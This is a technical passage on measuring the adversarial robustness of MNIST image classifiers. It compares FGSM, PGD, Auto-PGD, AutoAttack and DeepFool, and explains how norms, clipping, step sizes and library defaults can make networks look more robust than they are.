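| Direction of the step | Gain at L-infinity size 1 | Gain at L2 size 1 | Gain at L1 size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, $(1,-1,0)$ | 7 | 4.95 | 3.5 |
| Gradient, $(3,-4,0)$ | 6.25 | 5 | 3.57 |
| One pixel, $(0,-1,0)$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

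Each direction is the most effective only under its own norm. The differences are modest with three pixels but can be much larger with 784. Huang and colleagues attacked a LeNet that had reached 99.1% validation accuracy on MNIST, using perturbations of L2 length up to 4. At equal L2 length, the L2 step reduced accuracy significantly more than the sign step did. A study that plots accuracy under the sign attack against L2 length will therefore make a network look more robust to L2 attacks than it is.

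### What clipping takes away

To keep the image valid, the attack ends by cutting every pixel back to the allowed range:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta,\;0,\;1) .$$

Most MNIST pixels sit at one end of this range. A black pixel can only get brighter, so clipping removes any part of the step that would darken it. On a purely black-and-white digit, if brightening and darkening were equally likely to increase the loss at each pixel, clipping would remove about half of the sign step. The grey pixels in Fashion-MNIST leave more room for the step, but its backgrounds are also black.

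Suppose the first two pixels in the example are black. The gradient points toward brightening the first and darkening the second, but the second cannot get any darker. After clipping, the L-infinity step is $(1,0,0)$ with a gain of 3, and the L2 step is $(0.6,0,0)$ with a gain of 1.8. The L1 step is $(0,0,0)$, so the attacked image is identical to the original.

In L-infinity this loss is unavoidable, because one pixel's unused allowance can't be transferred to another. In L2 and L1 the attacker could have avoided it by using the whole budget on the first pixel, for a gain of 3 under either norm. A better L1 step would rank the pixels by gradient, skip those that can't move in the helpful direction and push the others as far as they can go, in that order, until the budget runs out. Plain FGM does none of this. Its L1 version changes a single pixel, which can move by at most 1, so a budget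 of 10 achieves no more than a budget of 1.

Without clipping, the attack would be stronger, but only because it could make pixels darker than black or brighter than white. The attack library CleverHans clips only when the user supplies the limits. Two studies with the same perturbation budget can therefore report different accuracies on MNIST because only one of them clipped.

### One name, several attacks

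Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the L-infinity step in 2014 and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it made a linear softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4%. The team argued that a classifier should withstand a budget this large because the digits are nearly black and white.

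The origin of the more general name is less clear. In the library's documentation, the CleverHans developers explain that they call the attack the fast gradient method because they extended it to other norms. The same explanation appears in *art.attacks.evasion*, part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another widely used library. In both libraries, FGM covers L-infinity, L2 and L1. But *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) uses FGM only for the L2 version, as do the library Foolbox and *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025).

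The "fast gradient L-infinity" method is different from FGSM. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues proposed dividing the gradient by its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute value among its entries, instead of taking signs. In the three-pixel example, this gives $(0.75,-1,0)$ and a gain of 6.25 instead of 7.

Formulas in documentation can also mislead. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives the FGSM step as $\varepsilon$ times the raw gradient, without the sign function. With that formula, $\varepsilon$ would not be a budget, because the size of the step would vary with the size of the gradient.

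ART has changed its L1 attack. Older versions divided the gradient by its L1 norm, which gives a perturbation of the right size but the wrong shape. In the example the old step is $(3/7,-4/7,0)$, with a gain of 3.57 instead of 4. A user reported this in the GitHub issue *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*. Élie Goudout then wrote a correction, the GitHub pull request *FGM and PGD*, which puts the whole L1 budget on the steepest pixel and covers every norm with $p\ge1$ through one formula:

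$$\delta=\varepsilon\;\mathrm{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q/p} .$$

Version 1.18.0 introduced the correction, but it is easy to miss because the release notes in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.18.0* list it as a change to PGD and don't mention FGM. ART's documentation for FGM still lists only the original three norms. Most new installations will have the corrected step, since version 1.20.1, from July 2025, accounts for 62.8% of recent downloads according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

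The new step is optimal when the loss is linear, but after clipping it can do worse than the old one. Suppose the 784 gradient entries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The largest will be about 3.3, so the new step raises the loss by at most 3.3 whatever the budget. The old step spreads its changes over many pixels and raises the loss by about 1.25 per unit of budget, or 0.63 if clipping removes half. At a budget of 10, the old step would therefore still raise the loss by about 6.3 after losing half to clipping. Real gradients are probably more uneven than this, which would favour the new step. Either way, L1 results from before and after version 1.18.0 come from different attacks, so a table of them needs to state the version.

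Both CleverHans and ART default to L-infinity with $\varepsilon=0.3$. Switching the norm to L2 without changing the budget makes the attack very weak, since an L2 length of 0.3 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by only 0.011. In L1, the same setting changes one pixel by 0.3.

Both libraries also compute the loss from the network's own prediction unless the user supplies the true labels. This guards against label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the true label reveals that label to the network. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), another survey, describes FGSM as prone to label leaking and credits the remedy to Kurakin and colleagues. Label leaking is mainly a problem for networks trained on FGSM images.

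Using the network's predicted labels in the attack can distort a comparison between families. If the network has already mislabelled an image, the attack pushes the image away from that wrong label and may push it towards the right one. An MLP with 87% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST mislabels 1,300 test images, and a more accurate CNN mislabels fewer. The experimenter can avoid this problem by supplying the true labels, or by counting an image as correct only if the network labels both the original and the attacked version correctly.

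### How the gradient gets back to the pixels

FGM uses the same formula for every kind of network, but the gradients that go into it are quite different. In an MLP with one hidden layer,

$$g=W_1^{\top} D\,W_2^{\top}(p-y),$$

where $p-y$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. With ReLU these slopes are 0 or 1, so $D$ just removes the inactive units. Until a step is large enough to switch some unit on or off, the logits are exactly linear in the pixels. Every pixel feeds every hidden unit, so nearly all 784 entries of the gradient will normally be nonzero.

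In a CNN, let $e_k(i,j)$ be the gradient that has come back as far as the map of filter $k$, just before its activation function. The pixel at $(m,n)$ then receives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(m,n)}=\sum_k\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}K_k(u,v)\,e_k(m-u,\,n-v) .$$

The gradient at an interior pixel is a sum of nine terms per filter, one for each position at which the filter covers the pixel. Max pooling sends the gradient back only to the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, so at least three quarters of the $e_k$ values are zero. Because the filter positions overlap, a pixel can still have a nonzero gradient when most of its terms are zero.

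The black background of a digit can also block the gradient in a CNN. Over an all-black patch, a filter's output before ReLU is its offset $b_k$, and if $b_k$ is negative, ReLU passes no gradient. Background pixels far from the digit may then have a gradient of exactly zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM leaves them unchanged. An MLP doesn't have this local region of zero gradient, because its hidden units respond to the whole image.

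A recurrent network contains a loop, and the chain rule does not apply to a loop directly. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) solved this by unrolling the loop into one copy of the network per time step. They noted that FGSM works on recurrent networks as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Pixel rows are continuous but words are not, so to attack an LSTM that classified film reviews, they had to swap whole words instead. Swapping an average of about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the LSTM misclassify every training review.

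For a plain recurrent network that reads 28 rows, unrolling gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=W^{\top}D_t\,(U^{\top}D_{t+1})\cdots(U^{\top}D_{28})\,V^{\top}(p-y),$$

where $D_s$ holds the slopes of tanh at row $s$. The bottom row has no $U^{\top}D$ factor and the top row has 27. If each factor shrinks the gradient by a fifth, only $0.8^{27}=0.24\%$ of it is left at the top row. If each factor enlarges it by a tenth, the top row's gradient is 13 times as large as it would be without these factors. LSTM gates make severe shrinking less likely.

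This imbalance affects the three attacks differently. FGSM discards the sizes and changes every row by the full $\varepsilon$, even where the gradient is tiny. The L2 step is proportional to the gradient, so with shrinking factors it puts almost everything into the last few rows, and the L1 step will usually pick a pixel there too. The bottom rows of an MNIST digit are mostly blank, and clipping removes any attempt to darken them. A recurrent network may therefore lose much less accuracy to the L2 and L1 steps than to FGSM because of the order in which it reads the rows. (If the early gradients round to exactly zero, FGSM misses those rows as well and the network looks falsely robust.)

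The repeated factors can also make a recurrent network more fragile. Deka and colleagues derived an upper bound on how far a perturbation can move the hidden state. In their bound, the effect of the state weights $U$ compounds exponentially over time, while the input weights $W$ contribute only linearly. The actual change in a trained network's hidden state may be far below this bound.

Before training, the three families may differ little in their vulnerability to FGSM. The attack's gain per unit of budget is the L1 norm of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures with random initial weights, this norm grows as the square root of the number of pixels, regardless of how the layers are arranged. All the networks here receive 784 pixels, so where the theorem applies, differences in the gain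 must come from training. The theorem seems least likely to apply to a recurrent network, which multiplies by the same matrix 27 times.

### Where one step falls short

For logistic regression, FGSM is exact. The score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the loss always falls as the score rises, so the step that most increases the linear approximation of the loss also most increases the loss itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

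The loss of a deeper network bends as hidden units switch on and off, so a step that starts in the right direction can overshoot. Take the margin $m$, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, and suppose that along the FGM direction it follows

$$m(\varepsilon)=0.4-2\varepsilon+5\max(0,\;\varepsilon-0.4) ,$$

as it would in a network where one ReLU unit switches on at 0.4. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the margin is 0.2 and the label is right. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ it is $-0.2$, so the attack succeeds. With $\varepsilon=0.6$ the margin is back at 0.2 and the attack fails, although a budget of 0.6 would have allowed the smaller step that worked.

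If this happens on enough images, accuracy under FGM rises again as the budget grows. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by a smaller one. A rising curve therefore means that the attack is missing adversarial examples. One fix is to count an image as misclassified if any step within the budget fools the network. ART has a similar option that lengthens the step in equal increments until the label changes, but the default increment of 0.1 can skip a narrow range of step sizes that cause errors.

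A curve that falls throughout can still be badly wrong. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small CNN on MNIST for two epochs and attacked it in L-infinity with FGSM and with 20-step PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step. They clipped the images to between 0 and 1 for both attacks.

| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Difference (points) |
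|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63 | 98.63 | none |
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

At a budget of 0.02, FGSM and PGD are almost equally effective, as the linear approximation predicts for small steps. At 0.30, both reduce accuracy to almost zero. The gap is large between these budgets, and at 0.15 at least 2,773 of the 10,000 test images survived FGSM but not PGD. The FGSM column alone doesn't show this gap, because accuracy there falls with each increase in budget.

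*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls FGM a weak attack by modern standards that remains highly effective against networks without robust training. The last row of the table fits that description, but the row for 0.15 fits it much less well. The middle budgets are also the most informative for comparing families, because accuracy there is well below its clean level but well above zero. If one family's loss curves more sharply than another's, FGM will miss more of that family's adversarial examples and make it appear more robust than it is.

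## Projected gradient descent: many steps inside a budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows a curved loss better than FGM because it recomputes the gradient after every short step. The name comes from optimisation, where the method usually minimises a function. An attacker wants to increase the loss, so the attack steps along the gradient instead of against it.

### The algorithm line by line

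The attacker chooses a budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $T$ and a number of runs $R$. For each image $x$:

1. Pick a random starting point. In L-infinity, draw a number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every pixel, add it, and clip the image to between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the best direction for the chosen norm.
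4. Project: if the total perturbation is now larger than $\varepsilon$, replace it with the nearest one that fits.
5. Clip every pixel to between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until the attack has taken $T$ steps.
7. Start again from line 1 with new random numbers, for $R$ runs in all. The image counts as misclassified if any run fools the network.

Lines 2 to 5 amount to

$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x+\Pi_\varepsilon(\delta_t+\alpha\,v_t),\;0,\;1\big)-x ,$$

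where $v_t$ is the step direction and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ the projection. With one step of size $\varepsilon$ and no random start, this is FGM.

PGD starts from a random point because it follows the slope of the loss uphill and can stop at a local peak, where every small change lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The peaks were far apart but very similar in height, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks.

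### Projection under the three norms

The last column of this table projects the perturbation $(0.5,-0.2,0.1)$ onto a budget of 0.3.

| Norm | Step direction | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | Cut each entry back to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | $(0.3,-0.2,0.1)$ |
| L2 | $g/\|g\|_2$ | Multiply every entry by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ | $(0.27,-0.11,0.05)$ |
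| L1 | Signs of the steepest few pixels | Shrink every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero | $(0.3,0,0)$ |

In L-infinity each pixel has its own limit, so the projection changes only the first entry. In L2 the perturbation has length 0.55, and the projection shortens it without changing its direction. Clipping comes afterwards and can only move a pixel closer to its original value, so the image stays within the budget. Clipping may leave part of an L2 budget unused, but later PGD steps can use it, whereas FGM takes only one step.

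The L1 projection is

$$\delta_i\;\to\;\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i|-\tau,\,0),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to $\varepsilon$. In the example $\tau=0.2$, which removes the two smaller changes completely. Multiplying all three entries by 0.3/0.8 would also satisfy the budget, but the result would be farther from the original perturbation.

L1 also needs a different step. The steepest L1 step changes a single pixel, so 20 steps can change at most 20 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore designed SLIDE, which moves every pixel whose gradient is among the steepest few per cent, all by the same amount. With a cut-off of 1%, each step moves about eight pixels. With an L1 budget of 10, SLIDE reduced an ordinarily trained CNN to 13.0% accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images,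 while EAD, an attack that needs more computation, reduced it to 18.8%.

SLIDE also ignores pixels that are already black or white and that the step would push out of range. Plain L2 PGD doesn't ignore these pixels, so it can waste most of each step on them. It may therefore have the same trouble as L2 FGM with the blank bottom rows when attacking recurrent networks.

### Can the steps reach the edge of the budget?

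In L-infinity, $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ can change a pixel by at most $\alpha T$. A random start may put the pixel at the wrong edge of the budget, $2\varepsilon$ from the value it should end up at. If $\alpha T < 2\varepsilon$, some pixels may not reach that value.

Hummel and colleagues used a step of 0.01, 20 steps and a random start for all their budgets, up to 0.30. Each pixel could therefore travel 0.2, while crossing the largest budget takes 0.6. Suppose that the sign of a pixel's gradient never changes, that the starting point $u$ is uniform between $-0.3$ and 0.3, and that clipping plays no part. The pixel then ends at $u+0.2$, or at 0.3 if that is smaller. Only pixels that start at 0.1 or above reach the edge, which is a third of them. One pixel in six starts below $-0.2$ and finishes on the wrong side of its original value. The mean displacement in the useful direction is

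$$\frac{1}{0.6}\int_{-0.3}^{0.1}(u+0.2)\,du+\frac13\times0.3=0.067+0.100=0.167 .$$

A single FGSM step moves every pixel by 0.3. If the loss were linear, this PGD attack would raise it only 56% as much as FGSM does, while using 20 times as much computation.

For other settings, let $s=\alpha T$. As long as $s\le2\varepsilon$, the share of pixels that reach the edge is $s/2\varepsilon$ and the mean displacement is $s-s^2/4\varepsilon$. With the same 20 steps of 0.01:

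| Budget | Pixels that reach the edge | Mean displacement | Compared with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | all | 0.100 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 67% | 0.133 | 89% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.150 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 33% | 0.167 | 56% |

PGD still did more damage than FGSM at every budget Hummel and colleagues tried, even 0.30. Recomputing the gradient at each step probably more than made up for the shorter distance.

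Clipping also helps because most MNIST pixels are black. A black pixel that needs to get brighter cannot start below zero, so about half of these pixels start at zero instead of moving in the wrong direction. Repeating the calculation for black pixels that need to get brighter gives a mean displacement of 0.242 at a budget of 0.30, rather than 0.167.

The published PGD curve is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack could reach every corner of the budget up to 0.10, but not from 0.15 upwards, so the accuracies there are probably too high. Repeating the attack at 0.15 from five random starts gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, but these runs cannot show whether the accuracy is too high, because all five had the same limited reach.

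A fixed step size can also distort a comparison between model families. Suppose an MLP loses most of its accuracy at a budget of around 0.10 and a CNN at around 0.20. With these settings, PGD attacks the MLP at full strength at those budgets, but the CNN at only about three quarters of full strength near 0.20. This shifts the CNN's curve to the right and makes its lead look larger than it is.

### A step size that grows with the budget

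Mądry and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments with varying budgets by setting

$$\alpha=\frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{T} .$$

The total travel is then $2.5\varepsilon$ for any budget $\varepsilon$. A pixel that starts at the wrong edge needs 80% of the steps to cross to the other edge, which leaves 20% for adjustments. With 20 steps and a budget of 0.3, the step size is 0.0375, almost four times the one Hummel and colleagues used.

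*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) follows this rule on MNIST, with 40 steps, one random start and budgets from 0 to 0.4. Accuracy for all three of its classifiers built on an ordinarily trained CNN had fallen to nearly zero by a budget of about 0.20, where Hummel and colleagues still measured 6.02%. The step size may have little to do with that difference, because the networks differed and one team trained for 50 epochs and the other for two.

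Khan and colleagues' most robust model compares each image with a learned example of every digit, and its training penalises the network for reacting strongly to small changes. At a budget of 0.20 it kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM but only 53% under PGD. They also report that in preliminary runs they mistakenly left the training penalty in the loss that the attack was maximising. This weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was. PGD should maximise a loss that measures only classification error.

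The rule fixes the total distance travelled but not the number of steps. Taking more steps follows a curved loss more closely but requires proportionally more computation. A sensible check is to double $T$, which halves $\alpha$, and see whether accuracy falls further.

### The 2017 MNIST network and what later attacks did to it

The best-known PGD results on MNIST come from a CNN that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The same design with ordinary training got 99.2% of the clean images right and 6.4% after FGSM. The adversarially trained version scored 98.8% on clean images and held up far better under attack:

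| Attack at budget 0.3 | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The 40-step attack used steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4. This is also less than $2\varepsilon$, and by the formula above a third of the pixels would not reach the edge. The paper that made PGD the standard attack therefore ran it at somewhat less than full strength in its basic setting.

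Twenty restarts of that attack broke another 2.8% of the images, or 280 of them. Restarts can help even though the losses from 100,000 starts were so similar, because an image close to the decision boundary needs only a slightly higher loss to be misclassified. Five test images are too few to show how common such cases are.

The same team also invited outsiders to attack a network of this kind, apparently a separately trained copy. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists the network's accuracy as 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under 100-step PGD and 89.62% under PGD with 50 random restarts. Outsiders submitted attacks until the team closed the challenge in May 2022, and the strongest, from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%. This was only 1.62 points below the result for PGD with restarts after nearly four years of attempts, so the network's L-infinity robustness is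 one of the better-tested claims in the field.

Most of the network's apparent L2 robustness was not real. An early version of the 2017 paper reported quite good accuracy under L2 attacks, even at a budget of 4.5. The later version withdraws this claim and reports that PGD significantly overestimated the network's robustness. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* found that the network was still highly susceptible to L2 perturbations, and that it was less robust than undefended networks to attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount.

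Tramèr and Boneh retrained the same design and measured the size of the error on 1,000 images. At an L2 budget of 2, accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. They traced the gap to the first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. An L2 attack can raise a black pixel past that threshold, but the gradient at black is zero, so PGD gets no signal to do so. An L-infinity attack cannot raise a black pixel past the threshold, so PGD works reasonably well there.

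### Auto-PGD: letting the attack choose its step size

The 2.5 rule is a reasonable default, but no fixed step size suits every network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared three step sizes on published defences, using 100 steps and five restarts for each. One adversarially trained MNIST network, attacked at a budget of 0.3, had accuracies of 87.16%, 87.40% and 90.19% with step sizes of 0.03, 0.075 and 0.6 respectively, a spread of three points that is enough to reverse a close ranking.

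Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole budget, and shortens it when progress stalls. It checks progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
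- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. This technique, called momentum, smooths the path while the steps are long. The long early steps explore the whole budget, and the shorter later ones refine the best point found. At a budget of 0.3, six halvings reduce the step from 0.6 to 0.009, about the size that Hummel and colleagues used throughout.

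On the network above, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 84.74%, well below the accuracy left by any of the three fixed step sizes. The gain is usually smaller. Across 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, mostly on colour images, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD variants on 32. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD variant that was most often the strongest of the six. In practice, Auto-PGD removes the need to tune the step size separately for an MLP, a CNN and an LSTM.

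The user still has to choose the number of steps, and software defaults can be too low. The library adversarial-attacks-pytorch runs Auto-PGD for 10 steps by default, whereas Croce and Hein used 100. With 10 steps, most checkpoints are one step apart, which is too close to tell whether the step size is working.

### AutoAttack and the price in gradients

A better step size does not help if the loss itself gives a poor direction. Croce and Hein therefore run Auto-PGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

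$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}} ,$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction and this loss unchanged, but it can push the cross-entropy gradient to zero. They combined both versions with two other kinds of attack into a fixed package called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps.
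- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes. With ten classes, that covers every possible wrong answer.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's output scores, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

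On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks did. For the network from the 2017 challenge, both forms of Auto-PGD left accuracy at 90.57% and FAB left it at 93.69%, while Square Attack alone left 88.56%. The four attacks together left 88.50%. On another defended MNIST network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did hardly any damage, leaving 99.10%, but the DLR version left 94.16% and Square Attack 90.86%. Even carefully tuned PGD, used alone, can therefore miss many adversarial examples on MNIST networks trained to resist them.

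AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. One of its leading models scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a version of Auto-PGD adapted to that model.

The cost depends mainly on how often the attack computes a gradient:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 10,000 images |
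|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 10,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 200,000 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 500 | 5 million |
| AutoAttack | about 1,900, plus 5,000 forward passes | 19 million, plus 50 million forward passes |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 5,000 | 50 million |

Comparing three families with five seeds each at six budgets multiplies these figures by 90, so AutoAttack could need up to 1.7 billion gradients. Each gradient also takes more computation for recurrent networks, because they do far more arithmetic per image.

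Two shortcuts reduce the computation without weakening the test. Once one attack has fooled the network on an image, the others can skip that image. And a perturbation that works at a budget of 0.10 also fits every larger budget in the same norm, so the experimenter can count the image as misclassified at those budgets without attacking it again. On networks with ordinary training, the first attack usually succeeds on most images at moderate budgets, so the full AutoAttack may take little more computation than its opening run of 100 steps.

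## DeepFool: measuring the distance to a wrong answer

DeepFool estimates how far each image is from a wrong answer by looking for the smallest change that produces a different label. Unlike FGM and PGD, it sets no limit on the size of that change in advance. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds the method up from linear classifiers, for which the method gives the exact distance.

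### One straight boundary

Take a classifier with two inputs and a score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. It gives one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary is the line where the score is zero. Suppose that $w=(3,4)$ and that the score of the image is 5. The attacker has to lower the score by 5. Since $\|w\|_2=5$, a change of length $\ell$ can lower it by at most $5\ell$, so no change shorter than 1 will do. A step directly against the weights achieves this minimum:

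$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w=-\frac{5}{25}\,(3,4)=(-0.6,\,-0.8) .$$

The first input lowers the score by 1.8 and the second by 3.2. In general, the distance to the boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. FGM takes the step of a fixed length that changes the score most, whereas DeepFool takes the shortest step that brings the score to zero. On this classifier, L2 FGM and DeepFool step in the same direction.

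### Ten classes, nine boundaries

A digit classifier can give nine wrong answers, so there are nine boundaries to check. If the network predicts class $c$, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ is

$$d_k=\frac{z_c-z_k}{\|\nabla z_k-\nabla z_c\|_2} .$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the rate at which the best step closes it. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest $d_k$. For L-infinity distance, the denominator uses the L1 norm of the gradient difference instead of the L2 norm, because L1 is the dual of L-infinity. The step then moves each pixel by $d_k$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient difference at that pixel. For the two-input classifier above, the L-infinity distance is $5/7 \approx 0.71$.

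Here is an invented two-pixel image that the network labels as a 4:

| Other class | Logit gap | Gradient difference | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.30 | (3, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.48 | (3, 3) | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Class 9 has the second-highest logit, but its gap to the top logit closes slowly as the image changes. Class 7 is the nearest wrong answer in L2 distance, and class 1 is the nearest in L-infinity distance. Considering only class 9 would double the measured L2 distance.

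Because $d_k$ is a ratio, rescaling all the logits changes neither the distance nor the step. Very large logits therefore don't stall DeepFool, though they can stall PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

### Curved networks

The boundaries of a real network are curved, so DeepFool repeats the linear calculation:

1. Compute the ten logits and the gradient of each one with respect to the pixels.
2. Treat the network as linear around the current image and find the nearest boundary.
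3. Take the step that would just reach it.
4. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise return to line 1.
5. Multiply the whole perturbation by $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small number called the overshoot.

With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it is greedy and may not find the shortest perturbation. Two one-dimensional examples show what can go wrong. Let $m$ be the margin between the correct class and its rival after a change of size $\delta$.

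First suppose that $m(\delta)=0.75-\delta-\delta^2$, which reaches zero at $\delta=0.5$. The slope at $\delta=0$ is $-1$, so DeepFool takes a step of 0.75. This changes the label, so the attack stops and returns a distance 50% too long.

Now suppose $m(\delta)=1/(1+\delta)-1/2$, which reaches zero at $\delta=1$. DeepFool moves to 0.5, then 0.875, then 0.992, getting closer to the boundary without crossing it. An overshoot of 2% takes it across, since $0.992\times1.02=1.012$.

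The common libraries use different settings. The defaults below come from the documentation of Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART):

| Setting | 2015 paper | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
| Iteration limit | none in the algorithm | 50 | 100 |
| Classes considered | all | 10 most likely | 10 most likely |

The iteration limit rarely matters on ordinary networks, because DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations in the 2015 experiments. With ten classes, both libraries consider all of them by default. Considering fewer classes requires fewer gradients but could exclude the class with the nearest boundary, such as the 1 in the table for the invented image.

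### Accuracy after DeepFool says little

DeepFool has no limit on how much it can change an image, so a successful run leaves almost every network with an accuracy near zero. An MLP that fails after L2 changes of 0.5 and a CNN that fails only after changes of 5 would both score about 0%. Ranking networks by this accuracy, as one 2025 comparison does, ignores the distances that DeepFool measures.

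The little accuracy that remains after the attack can come partly from images the network originally got wrong. The published algorithm moves each image away from the network's predicted label, not the true one. If a network mislabels 200 of 10,000 clean images, DeepFool gives each of them a new label, and for some it will be the right one. A network that mislabels more clean images therefore has more images that the attack can correct.

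The distances $d_i$ give an accuracy for any budget in the same norm:

$$A(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ and }\ d_i>\varepsilon\big] .$$

An image counts as correct if the network labels the original correctly and the distance exceeds the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use essentially this formula for a whole family of attacks that search for minimum distances. Five images are enough to show how it works:

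| Image | Original label correct? | L2 distance found |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.4 |
| B | yes | 0.9 |
| C | yes | 1.3 |
| D | yes | 2.1 |
| E | no | 0.3 |

Clean accuracy is 80%. It falls to 60% at a budget of 0.5, where image A is lost, then to 40% at 1.0, 20% at 1.5 and zero at 2.5. Image E never counts as correct because the model mislabels it even without an attack, and its 0.3 is the distance from that wrong label to another label. Someone who forgot to check the original labels would count E as correct and report an accuracy of 100% at a budget of 0.2.

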